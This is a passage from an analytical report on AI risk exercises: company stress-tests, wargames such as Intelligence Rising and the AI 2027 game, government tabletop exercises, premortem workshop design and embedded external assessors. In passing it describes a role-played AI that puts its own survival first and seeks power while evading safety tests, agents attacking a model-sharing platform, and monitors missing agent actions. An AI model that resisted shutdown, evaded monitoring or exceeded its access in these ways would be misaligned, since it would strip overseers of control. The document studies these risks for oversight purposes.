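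The teams knew there was something to find, which nobody knows before a real launch. Still, the game measured whether skilled people could catch a misaligned model, where previously there had been little more than opinion. The fourth team's failure also suggested that an outside evaluator with only ordinary access might miss what an insider would catch. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with its first broad assessment of a new model's alignment. The researchers had presented their game as practice for such audits, so it probably contributed to the change in procedure, though it is hard to say how much.

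The team has also criticised written arguments. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic published the review alongside one from METR. The team and METR both broadly accepted that the risk was very low. An internal team's agreement is hard to interpret, because the team may have found no serious flaw or may have shared the report's assumptions. In later reports, METR criticised weaknesses that remained after Anthropic's own checks.

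Hubinger's public statements leave little doubt that his worry is sincere, which should help, given Nemeth's results on dissent. But colleagues know that the team's job is to object, and in those experiments the label of devil's advocate weakened even a sincere argument. Demonstrating a failure may avoid this problem, since an experimental result doesn't depend on the presenter's sincerity.

### Intelligence Rising

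Simulations run by outsiders can put players in charge of an entire company. Of these, Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. It grew out of role-playing sessions among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported more than thirty events with early versions of the game, and hoped it would train organisations to notice strategic mistakes they could still avoid.

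*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured version. Two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its research effort. A "technology tree" shows which advances in AI depend on which others. Teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. Teams also have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), which their actions use up or increase.

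With only two actions, players can't attend to everything. If the players running a company want to lobby a government, recruit a rival's researchers and set up an independent safety review, they have to give up one of the three, knowing that the other company may be using both of its actions to get ahead.

Facilitators ran 43 games of this kind between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours of play in all, averaging four to five hours each. Outside conferences, a typical game had eight to twelve players. The 2024 preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that at least 39 of the games included someone with expert knowledge. Four games were with AI companies, which the preprint does not name.

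The facilitators recalled that players running companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority inside their firms. They recalled no team that delayed a deployment because of safety. Critics say much the same about the real companies. The players' behaviour could have been implicatory denial or simple deceit, and only they would know which.

The evidence for this pattern is what three senior facilitators remembered from four years of games when a specialist in eliciting expert opinion questioned them. "Often" is their impression, not a count. A facilitator will probably remember a company that misled a president better than one that quietly paid for its safety team. People who developed the game also helped write the article, and they acknowledge that their own views may have influenced what they noticed. The finding covers the games as a whole, so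 it doesn't show how the staff of the four AI companies played.

None of this is evidence that anyone changed their mind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a separate evaluation based on the participants was on its way, but it does not appear to have come out. So far, the record of the game covers the dangers players voiced and the mistakes they made in character, but not what they believed or did when they went back to work.

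Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless said that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. A game played by a few hundred people can show that such behaviour comes easily to people in that position, including those who know a lot about AI, but it can't validate a forecast about real companies.

### Playing the rogue AI

More staff from named developers have taken part in an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the group's AI 2027 scenario, AI systems improve themselves until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. The group reports on the scenario's website that it has run the exercise more than thirty times, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American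 company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the US president, one who played the president's chief of staff, and one who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its own successors.

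A dice roll determined what the AI would value, because the designers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as people want. Adler's roll gave him a character that would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose, though it wasn't evil. He then had to work out how such a system would get its way against people who could still switch it off.

Adler, a former employee of an AI developer, published his account in June 2025 under the title *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He already agreed with the designers that the problem of controlling AI was unsolved, but he says that playing the role helped him see it from the AI's side. By his account, then, the exercise changed how he understood the danger rather than whether he believed in it. That could still be valuable, since many people who accept a risk in general have never considered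 how it would unfold.

Adler had also left OpenAI by then, so he could not have delayed a launch there. The current employees who played might have raised something at work afterwards, but the designers report only that many participants found the exercise helpful for their own thinking.

In one session, the American companies' safety tests failed to detect that the AI was misaligned. The tests looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, but this AI sought power while keeping within certain ethical limits. Although the exercise was about a distant catastrophe, it led a player to question whether developers today have good tests for this kind of AI. A developer could check that right away without accepting the rest of the scenario.

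Executives are harder to recruit than researchers. *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* gives an attendee's account of a preview of The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about forty players. Over three rounds, players took roles such as OpenAI, Anthropic, investors and the Chinese government. The attendee found the idea extremely interesting but the game too lightweight, and blamed the constraints of Phoenix's time and audience. Phoenix was about to present the game to some important AI executives at a conference, though it is unclear whether they played. If busy executives will only play a short game, the people with the most power to act on an exercise may get the least substantial version of it.

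### Exercises with governments

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first joint government-industry simulation of a cyberattack on an important AI system. More than fifty specialists took part in the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the other companies present.

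CISA kept the details of the incident secret, as is usual for such exercises. The participants discussed current threats and how companies and officials could share information about them. Afterwards the agency had a better idea of whom to call at each company, and the companies knew whom to call in government. CISA also planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025 after a second exercise.

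More was done after this modest session than after the more dramatic simulations. It also required little of the companies. Their staff had no reason to resist the idea that hackers might attack them, and a list of telephone numbers didn't require anyone to give up a product launch. The agency had already planned the playbook, so the exercise probably did more to improve that decision than to change it.

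The research organisation RAND has designed exercises in which the company is much less of an ally. In its "Day After" method, players start in the middle of a crisis and must respond. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) used the method for American national security in *Infinite Potential*, with someone playing the national security adviser to lead the discussion. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and reported on them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

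In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run, so any influence the cabinet had over the first developer was now of little use.

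The officials had no trustworthy way to judge FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased, and on whatever else the developer chose to tell them. They spent part of the exercise debating whether the situation was a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. Their priorities afterwards included thresholds agreed in advance and independent experts who could evaluate models.

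This dependence makes a developer's blind spots more dangerous. If a company sincerely but wrongly believes that its monitoring works, the government will receive that belief as expert advice. Officials who have praised and paid the company have their own reasons to accept it.

It isn't clear how much of this the officials discovered themselves and how much the designers gave them. The government's investment in FlowGPT was part of the story from the start. But real governments often depend on companies for information about their models, so the officials were at least practising with a problem they are likely to meet. Shamir and colleagues report the dangers and remedies that participants named as priorities, which doesn't show whether any of the three governments then hired evaluators or set thresholds.

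The table sets out how far the public evidence goes for each exercise.

| Exercise | Danger voiced | Belief changed | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling under safety frameworks | Yes, mainly misuse by outsiders | Unknown | It guides which tests companies run |
| OpenAI's safety drills | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's stress-testing | Yes, including flaws in its own methods | Unknown | Probably contributed to alignment assessments before release |
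| Intelligence Rising | Yes, in facilitators' recollections | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Yes | Yes, by Adler's own account | Not shown |
| CISA's exercise of June 2024 | Yes, attacks by outsiders | Unknown | New contacts, and lessons for a planned playbook |
| RAND's European exercises | Yes, including dependence on the developer | Not shown | Not shown |

### Do the designers write the ending?

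If a simulation ends in catastrophe, a sceptical manager can object that the designers built in that outcome. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI progress follows the group's own forecast, so players can't discover that progress is slower than the group expects. Intelligence Rising assumes something like a race between companies and states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which is reasonable for a teaching game but makes it harder to treat the exercise as a neutral test.

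If a die gives the AI dangerous values on any roll from one to four, and an AI with dangerous values always wins, about twenty games in thirty will end in disaster. A headline saying that two-thirds of simulations ended in catastrophe would be accurate, but the figure would come entirely from the designers' decision to make four faces of the die dangerous instead of two.

Facilitators have a subtler influence, because they decide whether a move works when the rules don't cover it. A facilitator who expects secret safety agreements to collapse will tend to let them collapse, perhaps without noticing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that military wargames commonly use separate adjudicators to judge moves, so that players have less reason to distrust the facilitator. An AI company could appoint an adjudicator who thinks the scenario is overblown.

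Built-in assumptions matter less if the exercise tests how people respond. People accept that a fire drill assumes a fire because its purpose is to check whether the doors open, not to estimate how common fires are. Bank supervisors likewise test banks against an imagined crash without claiming that one is due. The assumptions cause problems when people cite a game's outcome as evidence about the world, or when players dismiss a real weakness in their company because they reject the scenario that exposed it.

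Comparing games can also be more informative than any single ending. In one version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a worried and competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the worried and competent government was China's, and the AIs won. The difference suggested that China would have much less leverage than the United States to bring about a pause, which the designers hadn't simply assumed, although they had chosen both starting points. With only one game of each kind, the difference could still have been due to the players, and at least one person involved thought that China could have played more boldly.

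The other common objection is that the players in these games are already convinced that AI risk is serious. Recruiters for Intelligence Rising relied largely on word of mouth, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* acknowledges that players came mostly from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Their responses are poor evidence of whether a game can persuade a sceptic, and Adler's account has the same limitation.

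But the same objection strengthens the finding about companies. If players who came because they were worried about AI still neglected safety once they had a company to run, the pressure of the role must have been fairly strong. They may have been acting out their idea of a ruthless chief executive, and they risked nothing by doing so. Even so, a manager who is sure that good intentions will be enough could learn from watching well-intentioned people fail to act on theirs in a single afternoon.

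## How could an exercise bring a dismissed failure mode into the open?

The managers of an AI developer might all believe that they would delay a release if a safety test came back ambiguous a week before launch, even though nobody there has ever argued for this belief or asked what it depends on. The belief hides the possibility that the company would release the model anyway, much as OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

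The company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model completes 18%, with a margin of error of five points, so the true figure could be above 20%. A rival is about to release its own model.

An exercise to test the managers' belief could have the seven features in the table. Nobody has tested the whole design, and the support for its parts ranges from controlled experiments to consultants' advice.

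| Feature | Obstacle it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews first | People hide doubts from their managers | Fair for confidentiality, weak for the particular questions |
| Written answers before discussion | Groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows | Fairly good, from experiments |
| Independent facilitator | People don't trust someone who works for the plan's owner | Weak, mostly anecdotes |
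| Participants with real doubts | People discount role-played objections | Fairly good, but only in the laboratory |
| Informed outsider | Colleagues share the same assumptions | Weak, from case studies |
| Decision-maker in the room | Findings go to someone who can ignore them | Weak and mixed |
| Workable alternative prepared beforehand | People avoid a danger if they see no way out | Moderate, from theory, cases and one experiment |

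### Start with interviews

The facilitator first interviews people one at a time, for about an hour each. The interviews use the "seven questions", which came from Shell and were also used by the facilitators at Beta Co, CBC and Alpha-a. In the current version, in the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), interviewees begin with what they would ask a time-traveller who knew how things turned out. They also say what would have to change inside the organisation to bring about a good outcome. The interviewer avoids prompting them, because silence often means they are thinking.

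In a post republished by The Good Men Project, the futurist Andrew Curry reports that people struggled to begin with the time-traveller, so Curry now begins with the past. At the AI developer, the facilitator might ask when a test last gave an unclear result before a launch, and what the company did. Staff can describe a past launch more reliably than they can predict how brave they would be at the next one. Curry also complains that Shell's questions turn to the organisation's own affairs too early. Turning to them early is an advantage here, because the belief is about the company itself.

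According to the Government Office for Science, the first 12 to 15 internal interviews typically uncover most of the strategic issues. This is a practitioners' rule of thumb, and a danger that nobody thinks about could easily go unmentioned in fifteen interviews.

The facilitator then has to tell the group what they heard. At Alpha-a, the facilitators circulated anonymous quotations and most of the directors withdrew. A safer approach might be to circulate a list of assumptions instead. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* calls assumptions a "ghost scenario" when a strategy relies on them without anyone questioning them. For example, engineers designed British railway tracks for air temperatures of up to 27°C, and rails bent when the temperature passed 40°C in July 2022.

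*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how two companies found such assumptions. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they all agreed the business held. The management team then helped cut the list to three or four. Unum, a British insurer, took its assumptions from sources such as strategy documents and board minutes. An assumption like "we would delay" belongs to the whole company, so putting it on a list doesn't expose the engineer who doubts it.

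Both companies mainly examined assumptions about the outside world, such as the supply of raw materials or the effect of AI on jobs. Fazer had dropped its earlier questions about falling sales and margins partly because they were "too self-focused". An AI developer would have to use the method to examine its own organisation. The evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method, since two of the article's four authors work for the companies it describes.

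### When does anonymity help?

The best-known research on speaking up at work is by Amy Edmondson of Harvard on "psychological safety", a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) quotes two nurses from different teams at the same hospital. One said that because mistakes with their drugs were so serious, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson also studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn, for instance by discussing errors and asking for help. This is a correlation, and learning well may also make teams feel safer.

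Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. Over six weeks, the company emailed some managers to encourage regular one-to-one meetings with their staff. Psychological safety rose by 2.2% where the emails told managers to focus on each employee's personal needs, a small effect, as might be expected from a few emails. However, employees felt no more able to speak their minds in the wider organisation. Similarly, the engineer who runs the AI developer's safety test might be frank with teammates but say nothing to the executive who approves launches.

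The engineer may have good reason to be careful. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) describes a survey of 138 pairs of co-workers in Belgium. Employees whose co-workers reported more constructive resistance to supervisors were more likely to rate those supervisors as abusive. The survey doesn't show whether the resistance or the abuse came first, and bad supervisors presumably provoke more resistance.

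Anonymity makes people more willing to speak. The Institute for Public Relations summarises two experiments by Mao and DeAndrea (2018), with 300 students and 260 members of the general public. Participants were more willing to criticise their organisation on an online platform if it didn't verify their identity and if only a few people would see the complaint. But they reported only what they intended to do, and nobody's job was at risk.

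Anonymity can make criticism less effective once it reaches a manager. Two management professors, Detert and Burris, give three reasons in a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in Ombuds Blog's *HBR Article Poses Questions for Ombuds* (2016). A promise of anonymity implies that speaking openly is dangerous, and it can lead managers to hunt for the critic. It also makes a complaint hard to investigate, because the investigator can't ask questions without revealing who made it.

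Research suggests ways to reduce these problems. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that managers changed their behaviour less after voluntary criticism from staff if it was anonymous, but that this effect weakened when the company required everyone to give feedback. Managers may find it harder to dismiss compulsory feedback as the work of someone with a grudge. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2021) found that investigators trusted anonymous whistleblowers less than named ones if the whistleblower could only send a report. The difference was not statistically significant when investigators and whistleblowers could exchange messages.

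The facilitator should therefore interview everyone who works on the launch, not just volunteers, and should be able to go back to them with further questions. Hearing the concerns secondhand may even help the executive take them seriously. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, analysed over two million internal reports at American companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. These reports came through formal reporting systems, though, and an executive might treat doubts about a launch differently.

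Anonymity offers little protection if only three people run the test, because everyone will know which of them worries about the margin of error. The facilitator should then ask that engineer whether to raise the point, and accept a refusal.

### Who should take part?

The facilitator should not report to the person whose plan is under test. Detert and Burris describe an employee who wouldn't take a problem even to an ombudsperson, a confidential adviser for staff. Asked why, the employee replied, "Who pays his salary?" In a comment on Ombuds Blog, a reader objected that organisations do pay ombudspeople but accept that they must keep confidences. The AI developer could likewise promise to respect the confidences of a facilitator who reports to a board committee instead of the head of product. The company would still pay the facilitator, and none of these studies compares independent facilitators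 with other kinds.

Some participants should really doubt that the company would delay, because sincere dissent prompted better thinking than role-played dissent in Nemeth's experiments. The organisers can probably identify these people from the interviews. Inviting two or three would be sensible, so that nobody has to defend an unpopular view alone.

An informed outsider can question what colleagues take for granted. At CBC, the whisky bottler, one manager said the outsider's ideas had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". Unum invited an executive who had recently helped lead one of its closest competitors. The AI developer might invite someone who has managed launches at a rival and can say how much a week's delay mattered a year later. But excitement in a workshop is weak evidence that an outsider helps, and nobody ran the same workshops without one for comparison.

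The executive who can delay the launch should be there too. The Government Office for Science advises that futures work has an impact when decision-makers take part, rather than just receive a final report. Their participation isn't enough by itself, as the withdrawals at Alpha-a showed. An executive's presence may also make others more cautious about what they say. As a compromise, the executive could write down answers like everyone else and speak last.

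Before the workshop, someone should prepare at least one workable alternative, because managers who see no way out of a danger tend to avoid thinking about it, as Beta Co's did. At the AI developer, the obvious choices are to release the model on time or delay it and lose ground to the rival. A third is to release it on time to a few hundred vetted customers, with its riskiest functions switched off, while the testers repeat the test. The executive can then take the ambiguous result seriously without giving up the launch.

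### Three things that have to go right

The workshop should begin with everyone writing in silence. Edmondson cites research by Stasser and Titus which found that group members tend not to share what only they know, so they spend most of a discussion on what they all know already. Writing first also stops people from adjusting their answers to the executive's. The Delphi method is a longer version, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see a list of the group's responses between rounds.

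The facilitator asks participants to suppose that the next model is one that would get an ambiguous result. They then list what would have to go right for the company to delay, much as Shell's planners did for the "three-miracles" scenario:

1. The test finishes in time.
2. The result reaches someone with the authority to delay.
3. That person delays, although a rival is about to release.

The managers' original belief took the first condition for granted, because it began with a result that had already come back.

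Participants privately write down a probability for each condition and their reason for it. If they all give each of the three conditions a 90% probability, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

They may well not be independent. A rushed launch could both delay the test and make the executive less willing to wait. Each condition fails 10% of the time. If the failures never coincide, at least one happens 30% of the time, and the company delays in the other 70%. If they always coincide, the company delays in 90% of cases. So without assuming independence, participants can say only that the probability is somewhere from 70% to 90%. In general, if the three probabilities are *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance *P* that all three conditions hold satisfies

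max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) ≤ *P* ≤ min(*a*, *b*, *c*).

If the facilitator asks how likely each condition is given that the previous ones have held, participants can multiply their answers without assuming that the conditions are independent. Three answers of 90% then give a 73% chance that all three conditions hold.

Participants who felt certain that the company would delay now have to reconcile that with their own figures, which imply that it would not delay in 10% to 30% of such cases. They also learn that the plan can't be more reliable than its weakest part. If an engineer agrees with the other two figures but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the executive would delay, the overall chance of a delay is between 40% and 60%. The group can discuss why the engineer said 60% and the head of product 95%, which is likely to be more useful than discussing whether the company is responsible.

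They made up the 90%, and the calculation doesn't test it. Nor does it show whether they have listed every condition. They could have left out, for example, that someone has to recognise 18% as an ambiguous result and not a pass. But as with Shell's miracles, they should list only necessary conditions, since ten independent ones at 90% would have only a 35% chance of all holding. The 27% is the chance of failing to delay, not the chance of disaster, because the model may be harmless.

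The written reasons may be more useful than the numbers. Suppose the engineer writes that the full test takes nine days, and the launch manager writes that the final version of the model is usually ready eight days before release. Both gave the first condition 90% because neither knew the other's fact. When they compare reasons, they realise that the test usually finishes a day after the release. They lower that probability to 20%, so the chance that the company would delay in time can't be higher than 20%.

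### Write down what happens next

The group can now replace its belief with instructions. The test takes nine days, so the company needs the final version sixteen days before release, instead of eight, to have a result seven days before release. Moving that deadline deals with the first condition. For the other two, the group agrees on a warning sign and a response.

| Part of the output | What the group agrees |
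|---|---|
| Warning sign | Seven days before release, the test has no result, or its margin of error includes 20% |
| Response | Only vetted customers get the model, with its riskiest functions off, until a repeat test gives a clear pass |
| Owner | The head of testing, who sends the result straight to the executive who approves launches |
| Review | The day after the next release, or 1 March if that comes first |

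The warning sign is specific enough that two people looking at the same result would agree on whether it had appeared. The response also covers the case where there is no result, which a hurried team might otherwise treat as a pass.

According to Ramirez and colleagues, Fazer's managers learned that people too easily put scenarios aside unless the company builds them into its existing processes. The AI developer should therefore put these four lines in the launch checklist its staff already use, instead of in a separate workshop report.

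### How would the company know whether it worked?

To learn whether the exercise changed beliefs, a company should ask participants for private probability estimates before and after it. They should estimate separately how likely the company was to delay under the old procedure and how likely it is to delay now. If the exercise exposed a real weakness and the group fixed it, the estimate for the old procedure should fall, and the final estimate for the present should be higher than that revised figure. A single question would mix the two effects and might show no change.

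Beliefs can also shift for other reasons, such as an accident at a rival, so the company needs a comparison group. Suppose it has twenty launch teams and randomly picks ten to do the exercise now, while the other ten do it in six months. The average estimate for the old procedure falls from 90% to 65% among the first ten teams, and from 90% to 85% among the ten still waiting. The exercise then accounts for about 20 of the 25 points, subject to chance differences between the teams.

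The healthcare experiment is a good model for the details. Castro and colleagues registered their study publicly and used surveys from before and after the six weeks. An outside firm collected the answers and gave the company only the averages for teams with at least five responses. An AI developer's staff would probably want similar protection before admitting that they expected their executives to ignore a test.

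Twenty teams can reveal only a large effect. Several developers could pool their results, but they would have to agree on the questions first.

To check whether the new estimates are more accurate, someone would have to compare them with what companies did. If companies delayed thirteen launches after twenty ambiguous results, an estimate of 65% would look about right. One company could wait years for that many cases, but it can check other decisions much sooner. It can check whether the teams that did the exercise finished their final versions earlier than the others, and whether anyone followed the agreed response when the warning sign appeared. It can also check whether test results arrived seven days before release and whether they reached the executive. Whoever checks should not know which teams did the exercise.

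It is easier to ask participants whether the exercise was useful or changed their view of the organisation than to find out whether it changed any decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, for example, studies perceptions, which can improve without any change to the launch schedule.

### Can a vivid story mislead people?

A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem likely, and modern scenario exercises may make this worse. Unum's team used AI to make three-minute videos of life in 2040 under each scenario, which Ramirez and colleagues call "a powerful engagement tool". Their method assesses whether a scenario is plausible, not how probable it is. That is reasonable for stretching people's imagination, but an executive who has just watched a realistic film of an AI disaster may have trouble telling whether it is likely or only plausible.

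The design reduces this risk by collecting estimates before anyone tells a story. At the end, participants who have changed an estimate should say which fact changed their mind, such as that the test takes nine days. Being able to picture the story clearly is not a good enough reason. The facilitator can also tell an equally vivid opposite story, in which the company delays, the rival takes its biggest customers, and the repeat test finds nothing wrong. These precautions don't remove the bias entirely, and nobody has tested them together.

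How much the bias matters depends on how much the company would give up in response. If participants put the chance of a bad release at 10% when it is really 3%, finishing the model eight days earlier could still be worthwhile. Before cancelling the model, the company should want much better evidence than a workshop can provide.

### Can an exercise make a company too confident?

The AI developer's managers could leave the workshop more confident than before that they would delay, much as students in the lockdown experiment regained confidence after proposing solutions. They could also test a belief that would easily pass, then tell the public that they had examined their assumptions.

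The same arithmetic is a partial safeguard. Suppose the new schedule raises the first probability to 99% and leaves the other two at 90%. The company then has about an 80% chance of delaying if the conditions are independent, and between 79% and 90% if they may not be. The group has fixed the worst problem, but by its own figures there is still at least a 10% chance that the company fails to delay.

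The facilitator, not the managers, should choose which belief to test, and the record should list the conditions that nobody has checked. Here, one is whether the executive would delay with a rival about to release, since saying so in a workshop doesn't test it. An exercise that finds no problems should raise confidence only a little, unless it was likely to find any that existed. One way to check is to give the facilitator a launch plan with a known flaw, such as the old schedule with its missing day, and see whether a group that hasn't heard about the flaw finds it.

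## What would make an AI company act on the findings?

An AI developer can easily give a test eight more days before a launch. But suppose its next exercise finds that the system monitoring its AI agents misses a tenth of what they do, and that fixing it would delay the next model by a month. Even if everyone in the room believes this, the company may still release on time, because a rival would take its customers, because its lawyers don't want the problem in writing, or because nobody in the room has the authority to delay a release. The doubtful directors at Alpha-a were in much the same position.

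Competition can outweigh managers' belief in a risk, as an invented example shows. In each of three cases, the managers think there is a 1% chance of an accident that delaying a release by a month would prevent. The accident would cost the company £20 billion, so waiting saves it £200 million on average. If it waits alone, it loses £1 billion in business, so it doesn't wait. If its rival waited too, the delay would cost only £100 million, so it would wait. If the accident also cost people outside the company £180 billion and the company had to pay for that as well, waiting would save it £2 billion on average, and it would wait even if its rival didn't.

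### A warning on paper

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A premortem list with the entry "we released it although the monitoring didn't work" would help anyone who later sued over an accident by showing that the company knew about the problem. Courts can also award extra damages to punish a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in writing that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. After a newspaper revealed the memo, investors sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed much of the case to proceed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The case is a reason for companies to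 avoid telling investors that nothing has changed when staff have warned otherwise in writing, more than it is a reason to write less down.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege can protect some records because it covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions, but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The developer could therefore refuse to reveal what an engineer told its lawyer about the monitoring, but the engineer would still have to answer if asked under oath what the monitoring misses.

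Inviting a lawyer to a routine workshop probably wouldn't make its records privileged. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its law firm oversee a report by Mandiant, a security company that already worked for the bank. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report. The judges found that Capital One would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit, and that about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm had received copies. A scenario exercise held every year is even more clearly ordinary business. Secrecy also makes an exercise less useful, because a finding that only a few people may read can't go into the launch checklist.

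Some American courts have recognised a separate privilege for candid self-criticism, but many have not. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The court reasoned that companies have other reasons to review safety and would rarely stop because a court might see the results. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege in competition investigations doesn't cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers. An AI developer would be unwise to count on more generous treatment from Europe's AI regulators.

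Records can also help a company in court. A company that can show it found a danger, considered it and took a reasonable precaution is better placed than one that never looked. A clear warning with no reply is the worst document to have, so whoever keeps the record of an exercise should write the decision and the reasons next to each finding.

### Assessors inside the company

An outsider with access to the company can make a finding harder to suppress. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Developers' own exercises tend to leave out those procedures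 and norms.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team of six from METR had started work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

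METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto publication. The company can still require redactions in certain categories, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, model architectures and material covered by attorney-client privilege, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the content. Anthropic might be able to keep an awkward exercise out of METR's reports by running it through the legal department, because privileged material can be redacted.

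OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had already reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding such as "managers overruled the testers", which nobody outside could exploit.

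| Assessor | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice (six people, four months) | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
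| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work (six weeks) | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far, then possibly the monitoring | Restricted to the selected run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

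Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

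The rule on conversations matters most for organisational denial, because evidence of denial is often what people say to one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody trusts the monitoring, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

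Independence is another concern. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Gyges replies that accountants must meet a stricter standard, which would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR discloses that its shared research centre also hosts some AI company staff. In a field this small, people who understand the technology but know nobody at the companies may be hard to find.

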